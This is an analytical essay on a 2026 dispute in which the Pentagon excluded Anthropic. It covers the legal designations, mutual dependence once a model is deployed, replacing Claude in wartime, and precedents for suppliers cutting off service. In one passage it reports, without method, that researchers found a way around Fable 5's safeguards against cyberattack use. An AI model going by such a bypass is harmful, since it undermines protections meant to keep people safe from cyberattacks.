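The threat restrains the customer only if G is the smallest of the three. Suppose the forbidden use is worth 30 units to the customer, a sudden cut-off would mean a loss of 120, and the developer has an even chance of carrying out its threat. P × L is then 60, so the customer would rather obey than risk the cut-off. But if replacing the developer means a loss of only 18 units, as with six months on a frozen copy in the earlier example, the customer will replace it instead.

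A more believable threat doesn't help here. Raising P to 1 increases the customer's loss from ignoring the threat, but the customer can still leave at a loss of 18 units. Exclusion is attractive whenever another supplier is ready, as OpenAI was in February. A customer with no good alternative has a much higher E, so it may have to accept the restriction.

A developer can have the ability to refuse requests without being excluded. OpenAI says it can block requests and update the classifiers around its model, which gives it more control than Anthropic had, but it had accepted "all lawful purposes" and received a contract instead of a designation. The Pentagon seems to have cared more about whether a developer would refuse than about whether it had the means to.

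A presidential memorandum in June also barred vendors from disabling, degrading or modifying a model that troops depend on unless the government approves first, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*. A developer that can still stop its model may now have to promise not to do so without approval.

### A developer that openly declines to renew

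The bind is much looser for a developer that completes its contract, says it will not sign another, and helps the customer move to a replacement. It has not threatened to interrupt anything and leaves the installed copy alone. The June memorandum, at least as Constantin describes it, would not require the developer to sell the next version.

A designation would also be harder to justify, because refusing a future sale does not alter a product that the government already has. The Secretary could argue that withholding updates affects the product's "maintenance", a term in § 4713, and that it falls under the majority's broad definition of "deny". But he would still have to find that it was necessary to exclude a supplier that was already leaving, and that milder measures were unavailable.

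Some of the designation's supporters accept the distinction. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief on the government's side, wrote that a company may criticise the government "and decline its business" (Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*). He objected to a supplier that stays in the military's systems while keeping control over lawful uses. Lin likewise held that the department, as a customer, was free to choose another AI vendor.

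An orderly departure gives a developer a better legal argument, but officials who want to make an example of the developer can still act first and defend themselves in court later. Amodei repeatedly offered to help move the department off Claude if it wanted another supplier, and Hegseth designated Anthropic anyway. Anthropic's position differed somewhat from that of a developer declining to renew, because it wanted to keep the work on its own terms. But Hegseth could have accepted the offer and ended the relationship through ordinary contracting, without any finding about national security.

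How much exclusion would hurt a developer depends on what else it wants to sell. A company that is giving up all military work loses little from a bar on military contracts, but one that objects to a single programme and hopes to keep the others, as Google did when it left Project Maven, could lose them all. For such a company, the risk of a § 4713 designation is a strong reason to stay.

Declining to renew also does less to prevent a forbidden use, because the developer keeps providing the model until the contract ends and the customer can plan for losing it. An open refusal to renew may therefore avoid the bind largely because it puts so little pressure on the customer.

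### What refusal cost Anthropic

Anthropic's most certain loss was the Pentagon's own business, including the 2025 agreement. Civilian agencies also cut ties. The State Department told staff to "strip them out as a sub[contractor]", and the National Nuclear Security Administration issued stop-work orders. Lin's rulings gave Anthropic a chance to win back the civilian work, but could not make any agency buy from it.

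Estimates of the wider damage are much larger and less certain. Early in the Washington case, Anthropic presented evidence of possible cancellations worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. Reuters reported that by September the company said the designation had cost it billions in lost business and hurt its reputation before a stock market flotation.

These figures came from Anthropic, which was suing over the damage, and the early ones counted contracts it might lose. In April the D.C. Circuit called the financial risk "relatively contained", while Lin wrote in a heading of the August ruling that the government's actions "threaten to cripple" the company. Lin was also considering Hegseth's ban on all business between Anthropic and military contractors, which was much broader than the designation that survived and could have cut the company off from its cloud providers.

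Even a narrow designation can lead cautious contractors to stop uses it doesn't cover. After the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. A contractor with both military and civilian customers might find it simpler to drop Claude everywhere than to prove that no Pentagon project used it, and Anthropic would then lose sales that neither law forbids.

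But the damage had limits. Officials across the government were still interested in Mythos, Anthropic's model for cyber defence. Amodei discussed working together on it with senior White House staff on April 17, and the two sides stayed in contact while they fought in court. Reuters described the company's planned stock market listing as "highly anticipated" on the day the company lost its court appeal. An unusually good model made Anthropic harder to shun, and a developer with a more ordinary product could not count on that.

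The effect on competitors is harder to measure. OpenAI accepted the Pentagon's standard on February 27, then added limits on surveillance of Americans to its contract on March 2, so Anthropic's punishment did not stop competitors from asking for restrictions. They may have learned from it to ask for limits that the department could describe as existing law. On March 3, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that they might approve of one military strike and not another, but that "You don't get to weigh in on that" (quoted in Techdirt's *Anthropic stories*). Some employees of OpenAI and Google supported Anthropic in court, but in their personal capacities.

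The prospect of exclusion lowers w, the chance that the next developer will withdraw. Suppose a company would give up as much as $500 million to avoid helping with a use it considers wrong. It would withdraw from a $200 million contract. But if withdrawing also carries a 50% chance of exclusion, which would cost it another $1 billion in business elsewhere, the expected cost is $700 million and the company stays.

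That calculation varies greatly between companies. A developer with large commercial sales can survive without the Pentagon, and after Lin's ruling it has some reason to hope that courts will protect those sales, though perhaps only after months of uncertainty. A start-up that depends on defence contracts could lose nearly everything before a judge rules, so its threat to leave would be hard to believe even if its founders meant it.

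Anthropic's own refusals may now be more believable, because it has shown that it will accept a heavy loss to keep its two restrictions. The Pentagon has also shown that it will expel a supplier over them, so a future official would have more reason to keep a replacement ready.

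## How deployment makes each side dependent

A customer can replace a model cheaply on the first day of a contract, but a year later the switch may take months and a large budget, even if competitors have caught up, because the customer has built its own work around that model. The developer also comes to depend on the customer, because it has trained a special version of the model, hired engineers with security clearances and planned on the income.

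### Williamson's hold-up problem

The economist Oliver Williamson studied investments that are worth far more inside one business relationship than outside it. For example, a parts maker might build a factory next door to its main customer. Before construction, the customer can choose among many suppliers, and the parts maker among many customers. Afterwards, each would lose a good deal by leaving. Williamson called this change from an open market to a two-party relationship the "fundamental transformation".

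Either party can then take advantage of the other by reopening the terms, which economists call the hold-up problem. Suppose a military can buy equally good models from two developers at the same price. It picks one and spends $60 million fitting the model into its systems. To switch, it would spend another $60 million and lose $40 million worth of work during the delay. That developer can now demand up to $100 million more, in money or in restrictions, before switching becomes the better option for the military. The developer could not have demanded any of that before the military chose it.

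The military can also take advantage of the developer's dependence. If the developer has spent $30 million on a version of its model that nobody else will buy, that money is gone whether it stays or leaves. It will therefore accept worse terms as long as the contract still brings in more than it costs to serve.

In the 2026 dispute, each side could accuse the other of a hold-up. Hegseth wrote that soldiers would never be "held hostage by the ideological whims of Big Tech", according to Bloomberg's *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors* (2026). But Anthropic's restrictions predated the dispute, and the Pentagon asked to change them after Anthropic had built Claude Gov. On Williamson's account, that looks more like a hold-up by the customer.

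Emil Michael says he learned of the terms late. *Understand Anthropic vs. Department of War*, by the blogger CDR Salamander (2026), transcribes a podcast interview in which Michael recalled taking over the department's AI work six months into his job and finding 25 pages of restrictions. He said the department was then "single-threaded on this one vendor" and needed time to bring in others. This explains why the restrictions alarmed him, but it is not evidence that Anthropic had raised its demands.

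Williamson argued that such ties can also be useful, because each party can reassure the other by putting up a "hostage", something valuable that it would lose by breaking the agreement. Claude Gov worked somewhat like a hostage, since it would lose much of its value if the government left. The Pentagon also stood to lose its integration work, but it could use laws that no ordinary customer can.

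### What ties a military to one model

Many of the ties are small. An intelligence office writes prompts that tell the model how to summarise a report and what to flag, and adjusts the wording until that model gives good answers. A different model may respond differently to the same prompts, or return its answer in a format that the next program cannot read.

Before the ban, Defense One reported that operators replacing Claude would have to change how they fed data into the models and rethink how they shared data in real time with the intelligence agencies, which also used Claude widely. They would then have to check that the replacements worked as the military expected. Removing Claude was likely to take at least three months (quoted in Security Management's *Anthropic Refuses Pentagon Demand to Remove AI Security and Safety Guardrails*).

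Checking a replacement model takes time because models make different mistakes. After a year with one model, a military's analysts know roughly where it goes wrong and what to double-check. A replacement may score better on average and still fail at something the old model did well, so the military has to repeat its evaluations and the analysts have to learn the new model's weaknesses. A security official also has to authorise the new model for each network, since an authorisation for Claude doesn't cover a competitor's model.

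The military may also depend on Claude through its contractors without knowing it. Software companies build on one another's products, so the people using an application may not know that it sends some of its work to Claude. Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) pointed out that even making an accurate list of these uses, before removing any of them, can be complicated.

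Wei and Shu suggest that habit is another tie, as staff gradually adapt their expectations to what the supplier's model will and won't do. If they are right, a restriction could influence a military's work long after anyone last tested it, because staff would have stopped asking for what it forbids.

The connections that make a model hard to replace also make it useful. One US official told Vincent (2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*) that 20 minutes with Claude at home produced as much as four hours on government systems. The official blamed GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI service for unclassified work, which could not connect to email or let users build agents. Because the official was comparing a well-connected tool with a poorly connected one, the difference is weak evidence about which company has the better model. But a military could replace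 a tool as isolated as GenAI.mil much more easily than a well-connected one, and would lose much less if it stopped working.

### Removing Claude during the war with Iran

Officials knew in advance that removing Claude would be hard. The senior official who spoke to Axios in February conceded that the military would struggle to replace it quickly, because the other companies were "just behind" in specialised government applications. In *Anthropic's Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*, Duffy quotes a senior defence official who, speaking to Axios, called Claude "an enormous pain in the ass to disentangle" and promised to punish Anthropic for it.

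In his announcement on February 27, Hegseth wrote that the company "will continue to provide" its services to the department, according to WBHM's *President Trump bans Anthropic from use in government systems*. The United States and Israel began bombing Iran within hours, so American forces went to war using a model that their department had just labelled a risk.

CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology* cites sources who said the military was using Claude in the war. One source familiar with the work said Claude mainly sifted large numbers of intelligence reports, summarising them and finding patterns faster than a human analyst could. Mark Montgomery, a retired admiral at a Washington think tank, said the military was processing about a thousand potential targets a day and could prepare the next strike in under four hours. He was describing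 AI in the campaign generally, not Claude specifically, but his figures suggest how much work analysts would have had to take over if the software had stopped.

On March 6, Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, ordered commanders to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, including from systems for nuclear weapons, missile defence and cyber warfare. Contractors had to stop using the products in their Pentagon work by the same deadline. Only Davies could grant an exemption, and only for critical operations with "no viable alternative". A unit that wanted one had to submit a plan for reducing the risk. Nobody outside the department seems to know how many exemptions she granted, if any.

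Breaking Defense obtained a second memo that moved the deadline again:

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Deadline for removal |
|---|---|---|
| February 27 | Hegseth set a six-month transition | August 27 |
| March 6 | Davies gave the department 180 days | September 2 |
| April 2 | Davies issued a second memo with a new 180 days | September 29 |
| May 21 | The Air Force issued its own order | September 29 |
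| July 9 | The Air Force Research Laboratory notified its contractors | September 1 for those contractors |
| September 10 | Michael said about 90% of the classified work had moved | September 29 |

The delays don't prove that Claude was harder to replace than the Pentagon expected. Davies's second memo nearly repeated the first but dropped the statement that Anthropic was an unacceptable supply chain risk. She issued it a week after the California judge blocked one of the designations, so the department may have wanted an order that was easier to defend. Administration took much of the remaining time. The Air Force spent seven weeks writing an order of less than one page. Its research laboratory sent the July notice after more than half of the 180 days had passed, although some contractors had heard earlier.

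Replacing Anthropic's products still took time. On March 17 the Pentagon's digital and AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month even to start moving off those used in the Iran operations, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). In June the department was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI for its classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

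Palantir's Maven Smart System helps commanders and analysts combine information and find targets. Michael told reporters in September that the work on Maven had moved "months ago", and he expected to finish the rest by the end of the month. His forecast does not show that the department met its deadline, and the systems it left until last may have been the hardest to change.

Michael also said that Maven's users liked newer versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT "a lot better than Anthropic" and found xAI's Grok "way faster" than both. But he had led the fight with Anthropic, and the users were comparing new models with one the department had been trying to remove since March.

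Replacing a model while the supplier cooperates, as in this removal, is much less disruptive than losing it suddenly. Anthropic kept supporting the classified copies, and it could not have switched them off anyway. If the Pentagon had instead relied on a model running on the developer's servers, and the developer had stopped it on the first day of the war, analysts would have lost it weeks before Stanley's staff could begin installing another.

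Even if Anthropic had won both court cases, it would not have regained its old relationship with a customer that had already paid to replace it. Maven had stopped using Claude by the time the California judge set aside the first designation in late August. The appeals court upheld the second designation on September 25, as Reuters reported, four days before the removal deadline.

### Stopping a model that people rely on

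A developer that withdraws its model during combat may cause deaths. Analysts who suddenly have to read every report themselves could miss a missile launcher that is about to fire on their own troops. Commanders might also keep bombing at the same rate with less checking, and kill civilians whom a better summary would have identified.

Anthropic took this danger seriously even after the Pentagon had punished it. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote on March 5 that the company's top priority was to avoid depriving the military of important tools during major combat operations. He offered to keep supplying the models at "nominal cost", with engineers' support, for as long as the transition required and the government allowed. Anthropic was already preparing to sue the department when he made this offer. If it would not interrupt supply even then, w was close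 to zero for an abrupt cut-off in that war.

Michael has used extreme examples to argue that a military cannot depend on a supplier's permission. In the podcast interview, he said he asked Anthropic's leaders about a drone swarm attacking a base where a thousand soldiers were asleep, and then about a hypersonic missile that left two minutes to respond. He said they told him to call them, and later denied having said so. CDR Salamander compared needing a supplier's permission to planning operations in Afghanistan with allies whose governments restricted what their troops could do. In one example, only 100 of the 2,500 troops in a district could go on combat missions.

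These examples are about restrictions, and Anthropic's two restrictions did not obviously forbid defending a base. But the examples show an imbalance that any developer would face. Stopping a model during an attack can kill people within minutes, while the harm from a forbidden use, especially surveillance, may be gradual and hard to trace.

Continuing to supply a model can also kill people. If the military lets a model choose targets and it chooses badly, more civilians might die while it runs than after it stops. A developer that cannot see inside a classified network is unlikely to judge correctly whether that is the case, and most executives would probably avoid withdrawing the model because they would be directly responsible for the interruption.

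Dependence also gives the government a stronger reason to compel supply, seize the model or bring in other suppliers. So as L, the customer's loss from withdrawal, rises, s will probably fall along with w.

Suppose a developer can certainly stop a hosted model, so a is 1. The military depends on the model so heavily that its loss, L, would be 120 units, as in the earlier example. If there is only a 10% chance that the developer is willing to withdraw the model, and a 30% chance that the withdrawal would survive a government order, P is 0.03. The expected loss, P × L, is 3.6 units, so the threat of withdrawal deters only a forbidden use worth less than that to the military. These probabilities are invented, but they show how a customer can depend heavily on a model and still have little fear of losing it.

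### What the developer depends on

A developer can lose more than the Pentagon's direct payments. Anthropic's 2025 agreement was worth at most about $100 million a year, but many more customers use its models in work for the military. Alexander Harstrick of the investment firm J2 Ventures told CNBC that ten companies the firm backs had cut back their use of Claude for defence work within days of the ban and were replacing it, according to Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic*. Harstrick said that companies with large defence contracts interpret such requirements very strictly.

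A developer also depends on its cloud partners. Amazon provides much of the computing power that Anthropic uses and sells Claude to its own customers, so a dispute with Amazon over interrupting a military service could seriously harm Anthropic's business.

A developer that expects to need one government department's approval will hesitate to withdraw its model from another, even if it has given up on military sales. Curi (2026), in *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*, reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in early September, "We trust Anthropic", and that it had "done what we asked". Michael replied the next day that the company was still a supply chain risk. Anthropic had meanwhile given one of its founders, Tom Brown, a larger role in dealing with the White House. Lutnick's department administers export controls and the rules on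 rated orders, so Anthropic had good reason to seek his trust while it was suing the Pentagon.

Staff can push in the opposite direction, because a developer can't easily replace its best researchers. Google, for example, left Project Maven after thousands of employees signed a letter against the work and about a dozen resigned over it. In June 2018 the head of Google's cloud business, Diane Greene, told staff that the company would not seek another contract when the existing one ended in March 2019. Google then published principles that ruled out developing AI for weapons, a promise it dropped in 2025.

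Google's announcement gave the Pentagon about nine months to find other suppliers. American forces were fighting Islamic State at the time, but Google's image-recognition software was new, and analysts could still watch the drone footage themselves. The government therefore had little reason to compel Google to stay, or Google to fear that soldiers would die because it left. Both reasons would be much stronger if a company wanted to remove a well-established model from a major war at short notice.

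Other companies continued the work. Palantir became the main software supplier, and Amazon and Microsoft also took part. In 2024 the Pentagon awarded Palantir a contract worth up to $480 million for the Maven Smart System, which later used Claude. Google's employees had changed what the company did but had not stopped the programme. By June 2026 the Pentagon was testing Google's models, among others, to replace Claude on classified systems.

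A customer that watched Google leave Maven could reasonably conclude that staff pressure can end a contract even against management's wishes, which makes a developer's threat not to renew more believable. But Google's employees needed months to succeed, and they knew what the software was for. Staff whose model runs on a classified network may not learn of a forbidden use until the operation is over.

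### How a customer can reduce its dependence

Michael said in September that relying on one model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute, because the Pentagon would have had the same problem if that model had fallen behind its competitors. The obvious remedy is to use several suppliers, as the Air Force did in the 1980s when it divided its fighter engine orders between Pratt & Whitney and General Electric.

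A second supplier helps most if its model is already running. Suppose the second model is worth 16 units a month to the military, compared with 20 for the first. If the first developer withdraws its model, the military loses 4 units a month instead of 20, or 24 units instead of 120 over six months.

A ready replacement may also make the developer more willing to leave, because its departure no longer endangers anyone. The government also has less reason to compel it to stay. If w rises to 50% and s to 80%, P is 0.4, which makes the threat more believable. The threat is also more effective in this example, because the expected loss is 9.6 units, compared with 3.6 under deep dependence.

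A second running model also makes it easier for the military to exclude the developer. If the military would lose only 5 units from an orderly exclusion, it will not accept a restriction that would make it lose more. Duffy argues that OpenAI's only real means of enforcing its contract is its freedom to walk away. But with xAI's and Google's models already available on the same systems, the Pentagon could replace OpenAI much faster than it replaced Claude.

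Having several suppliers gives less protection if they might all leave for the same reason. If each of three developers has a 10% chance of withdrawing, and they decide independently, the chance of losing all three is one in a thousand. But proof of a massacre planned with AI could cause an outcry among the staff of all three companies in the same week. The chance of losing all three would then be much closer to 10%. The developers could also share a cloud provider, whose failure would affect all of them.

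The military also has to pay to integrate each supplier's model separately, because each needs its own prompts, evaluations, security authorisation and trained users. If it saves money by leaving a second supplier's model unused, it may find in an emergency that nobody knows how to use it.

Version pinning is cheaper, but the developer can still withhold support and later versions. Pinning can also make replacement harder, because users spend longer building prompts and habits around one version. A military that relied on pinning alone would have no alternative when the model became obsolete.

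Wei and Shu propose designing the whole system so that the military can swap models. The military would own a layer of software between the users and the models. This layer would send each task to a suitable model, convert the answers to a common format, and record which model and version produced them. It would also contain the rules about forbidden uses and human approval, so those rules would stay the same when the military changed suppliers. Wei and Shu also propose that buyers ask whether a mission could continue if one supplier changed its policy, withdrew its service or failed certification.

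Such a design would make it faster to replace a model, but the military would still have to evaluate the new one and retrain its users. A common format also makes it harder to use a model's particular strengths, so the military may give up some performance to keep its freedom to switch.

This kind of design may partly explain the speed of the Maven transition, since Palantir's software already connected Claude to its users. But a military that relies on that software to change models easily may be unable to replace Palantir. Palantir could then demand the better terms that model developers no longer can.

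## Withdrawals from customers abroad

A military outside the United States can also divide its work among several suppliers. But if an American developer decides to leave, the customer's government usually cannot force it to stay, because the weights, most of the engineers and most of the company's money are in another country. A defence minister could threaten the executives with prison, but could carry out the threat only if they entered the minister's country.

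A withdrawal will therefore usually survive opposition from the customer's own government, so s is close to 1. The developer's home government matters much more, because it can order the company to stop or continue serving a customer against the company's wishes. The Defense Production Act counts military assistance to other countries as national defence, so a President could try to use it to keep an American model running for Ukraine.

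A home government that cuts off foreign customers for its own reasons weakens the developer's threat. Suppose a forbidden use brings a 40% chance that the developer withdraws its model, and there is a 20% chance that the home government ends the service whatever the customer does. If the two are independent, a customer that obeys the restrictions has a 20% chance of losing the model, and one that breaks them has a 52% chance. The forbidden use adds only 32 percentage points, not 40. With h as the chance of a cut-off by the home government,

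extra chance of losing the model = P × (1 − h)

The customer also has a stronger reason to prepare a replacement, which lowers L.

### Five cut-offs since 2022

Only the last of these cases was mainly about AI models, but in all of them a customer relied on something that a company ran remotely.

| Case | Who decided | What stopped | How fast | What the customer did | Did service return? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
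| Starlink in Ukraine, September 2022 | Elon Musk, by an account that SpaceX disputes | Internet coverage around Kherson and in part of Donetsk | Without warning | Called the Pentagon and kept using Starlink | Yes, but nobody has established when |
| Maxar images for Ukraine, March 2025 | The US government | Accounts on a US government portal | Within days of a pause in US aid | Negotiated with Washington; it could still buy images directly | Yes, after about six days |
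| Microsoft and an Israeli intelligence unit, September 2025 | Microsoft | Some cloud storage and AI services | 50 days after a newspaper report | Moved its data elsewhere beforehand | Microsoft gave no date for a return |
| Microsoft and Nayara Energy, July 2025 | Microsoft, after EU sanctions | Email, Teams and access to company data | Four days after the sanctions | Sued, and moved its email to an Indian provider | Yes, after eight days |
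| Anthropic's newest models, June 2026 | The US government | Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for everyone | Within hours | Used other models and lobbied Washington | Fable 5 after 19 days; Mythos 5 in stages |

### Starlink and the disputed order of 2022

Musk's company SpaceX runs Starlink, which provides satellite internet through small dishes on the ground. Ukrainian forces relied on it from early in the war to fly drones and aim artillery. A Reuters investigation, reprinted in The Asian Age as *Musk shuts down Starlink service as Ukraine reclaimed territory* (2025), cited three people who said that Musk told a senior engineer to cut coverage around Kherson while Ukraine was trying to retake the region. Staff deactivated at least a hundred dishes on or around September 30, 2022. A Ukrainian military official said that troops failed to surround a Russian position at Beryslav as a result, although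 Ukraine later recaptured the town.

SpaceX called the report inaccurate but did not identify an error. A few months earlier, Musk had written, "We would never do such a thing." The evidence for an outage is good, since Reuters also spoke to a military adviser and to two people who lost their connections near the front. The evidence that Musk ordered it comes from three unnamed people, not all of whom could remember the exact date.

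A second story from that September concerns Crimea. Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography said that Musk had switched off Starlink coverage there to stop an attack on Russian ships. Musk replied that Starlink had never covered Crimea, and that he had refused a Ukrainian request to extend it. Isaacson later conceded that his account was flawed. In Musk's version, SpaceX withheld new coverage rather than withdrawing coverage Ukraine already had, though the effect on the attack might have been much the same.

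If the Kherson account is right, it weakens the assumption that executives will not interrupt a service during a battle. The three sources believed that Musk feared Russia would respond to Ukrainian advances with nuclear weapons, so he may have thought he was saving lives. He also controlled the company and did not have to persuade a cloud provider or a board. A developer that involved more people in the decision would probably act more slowly.

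But the outage was useless as a threat because nobody told the troops why their terminals had failed or what would restore them, and some suspected sabotage. SpaceX came closer to giving a usable warning in February 2023, when its president, Gwynne Shotwell, said that the company had never intended Ukraine to use Starlink for offensive purposes and had taken steps to prevent it.

Ukraine remained a Starlink customer afterwards. It had received more than 50,000 terminals by April 2025, and its president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, has since given Musk the country's Order of Freedom. According to PBS's *Zelenskyy gives Ukraine’s Order of Freedom award to Musk*, he also wants Musk to allow coverage over Russian territory so that Ukraine can use Starlink for long-range drone attacks.

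### Images that another government had bought

Maxar, an American company, sells satellite images to governments. It also hosts a portal called GEGD for the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which supplies the US military with maps and imagery. Through the portal, the agency gives more than 55 partner countries access to images that the US government has bought.

In March 2025 President Trump paused military aid and intelligence for Ukraine, and the agency suspended Ukrainian accounts. A military source told ABC News that Ukrainian forces lost access to Maxar's satellite imagery on March 6 (Seyler, *Russia conducts massive aerial attack*, 2025). Users received notices attributing the suspension to "an administrative request" (Euromaidan Press, *Maxar confirms US government blocked Ukrainian access to satellite data*, 2025). Access returned on March 12, a day after US-Ukraine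 talks ended the pause (Euromaidan Press, *Vital Maxar satellite imagery restores critical access to Ukraine*, 2025).

The NGA, not Maxar, decided to suspend Ukraine's access, and Maxar's other contracts continued. Industry sources in Breaking Defense's *NGA suspends Ukraine’s access to commercial satellite imagery* (2025) said that the government had not stopped their companies from photographing Ukraine and that Ukraine could still buy images directly, at least for the moment.

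An ally that used an American model through a Pentagon account would be in the same position. It could lose the model even if the developer had promised never to withdraw it. A direct contract with the developer would protect the ally against this kind of suspension, but not against an order from the American government to the developer.

### Microsoft in Israel and India

On August 6, 2025, The Guardian reported that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. The storage reportedly began in 2022. According to Lawfare's account of the reporting, Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data by July 2025. Microsoft (2025) announced a formal review on August 15 and said that its standard terms forbade this kind of use.

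On September 25 Microsoft disabled some of the cloud storage and AI services used by Israel's defence ministry. Its president, Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company would not provide technology for mass surveillance of civilians. Microsoft continued its cybersecurity work for Israel. Staff had protested for months before the withdrawal, including by occupying Smith's office.

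Microsoft was able to act even though it had promised not to read its customers' files. Its reviewers examined invoices, internal documents and emails, and found evidence of the storage in the Netherlands and of the use of AI services. But Smith acknowledged that The Guardian's sources knew things that Microsoft could not find out. A developer that hosts a model for a military might detect a suspicious volume of work from its billing records but still need a journalist to find out what the work was.

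Unit 8200 acted much faster than Microsoft. It appears to have moved the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of the report, and intelligence sources said it planned to put them on Amazon's cloud, according to the Irish Examiner's *Microsoft blocks Israel’s use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians*. ComplexDiscovery's *Microsoft Disables Cloud Services for Israeli Intel Unit Citing Surveillance Misuse* cites Israeli officials who confirmed that the unit had backed up everything before the cut-off.

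Microsoft therefore ended its own involvement, but the surveillance probably continued. A hosted AI model would have been harder to replace than storage. The unit could copy its recordings because they were its own files, but a customer that uses a hosted model never has the weights to copy.

Nayara Energy's case shows what a host country's courts might do, although Nayara is not a military customer. It runs a large oil refinery in western India, and Rosneft, the Russian state oil company, owns about 49% of it. The European Union sanctioned Nayara on July 18, 2025, and Microsoft suspended its services to the company on July 22. Employees lost access to their email, and Nayara said it could not reach its own data even though it had paid for its licences in full.

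Nayara sued Microsoft in the Delhi High Court, arguing that neither American nor Indian law required the suspension and that Microsoft had acted on its own reading of EU sanctions. Microsoft restored the services on July 30, just as the court was due to take up the case, so the court did not have to rule on Nayara's claims. The lawsuit probably helped, but Microsoft was also talking to the EU about keeping the service going, and it had a large Indian business to protect.

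The pressure on Microsoft came from neither its home government nor its customer's. A multinational supplier must consider the law wherever it has offices and sales, so an American developer with a large European business might drop an Asian customer because of a decision in Brussels.

### The export control directive of June 2026

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations in Project Glasswing, its programme for finding and fixing flaws in important software.

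Three days later, at 5:21 p.m. Washington time, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required Anthropic to get a licence before providing either model to any foreign national, in the United States or abroad, including its own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so within hours it suspended both models for everyone, including Americans.

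The government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that the company had refused. On the evening of the order, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the flaw as narrow and disputed that it justified recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people. Anthropic later found in tests that several weaker models could identify the same software vulnerabilities.

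Allies received no special treatment. The British prime minister's office asked for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance", according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026). The EU negotiated with the White House instead of Anthropic, because only the White House could change the order. Anthropic had just offered Mythos to the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, but withdrew the offer on the day of the letter. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* reports that more than 100 American and allied security experts signed an open letter against the restrictions.

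Service returned in three steps:

1. On June 26 Lutnick exempted certain "trusted partners" from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's. The partners were all American companies and agencies, as Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) points out.
2. On June 30 he lifted the controls on both models. His letter said that Anthropic no longer needed a licence for their export, including "deemed export", meaning release to a foreigner inside the United States (Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026)).
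3. On July 1 Fable 5 became available again worldwide. Anthropic was still working with the government on extending Mythos 5 to more American and foreign partners.

Lutnick lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed, among other conditions, to look for security risks and deal with them, according to a letter that Reuters saw and DW reported. Anthropic also promised to give officials earlier access to powerful new models and computing power for testing them. Foreign customers lost a service in a dispute about the developer's safeguards, and they could not have prevented it under their own contracts.

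The episode is good evidence of how quickly customers can lose a hosted model, but weaker evidence of how much the loss harms them. Customers had used Fable 5 for only three days, so few can have built much around it. They could still use Claude Opus 4.8 and Anthropic's other models. Some companies, including Cisco, also kept an older version called Mythos Preview, according to The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*. A wartime order covering every Claude model would have done far more harm if it came after customers had spent a year adapting to them.

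### Whether using a hosted model is an export

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. The department does not have to consult the public first, so the requirement applies at once. It has often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to specific Chinese customers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) called this letter's breadth unprecedented because it covered foreign nationals everywhere.

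According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter cited two sources of authority. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The department's export regulations let it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Neither obviously justifies an order that also covers a British hospital or a French bank.

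A more basic problem is that a user of a hosted model receives only its answers. In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department said using software remotely is not an export if the supplier transfers no technology or source code. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend export controls to remote use, which suggests many lawmakers thought existing law did not cover it.

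Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the government's likely answer, which is that a foreign laboratory could put huge numbers of questions to a model and train its own model on the replies. This technique, called distillation, lets a rival copy some of a model's abilities without seeing its weights. But under the department's rules, merely potential access to technology does not count as releasing it. The rules on releases to foreigners inside the United States also exclude finished software, even though an expert can sometimes recover the source code from a finished program. The essay concludes that treating a chat with a model as a release of its technology is "a considerable stretch".

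Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, was somewhat more favorable to the government's position. He thought some of a model's answers might count as technology, such as instructions for a cyberattack. Banning all foreign use would then be lawful only if Anthropic's filters were too weak to stop such answers, which was the point in dispute.

Legion LegalTech, an American customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23 and argued that the order exceeded the department's powers. In its complaint, it called Fable 5 "integral to building and operating its platform" (MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026)). The department lifted the controls a week later, before any court had ruled on the question.

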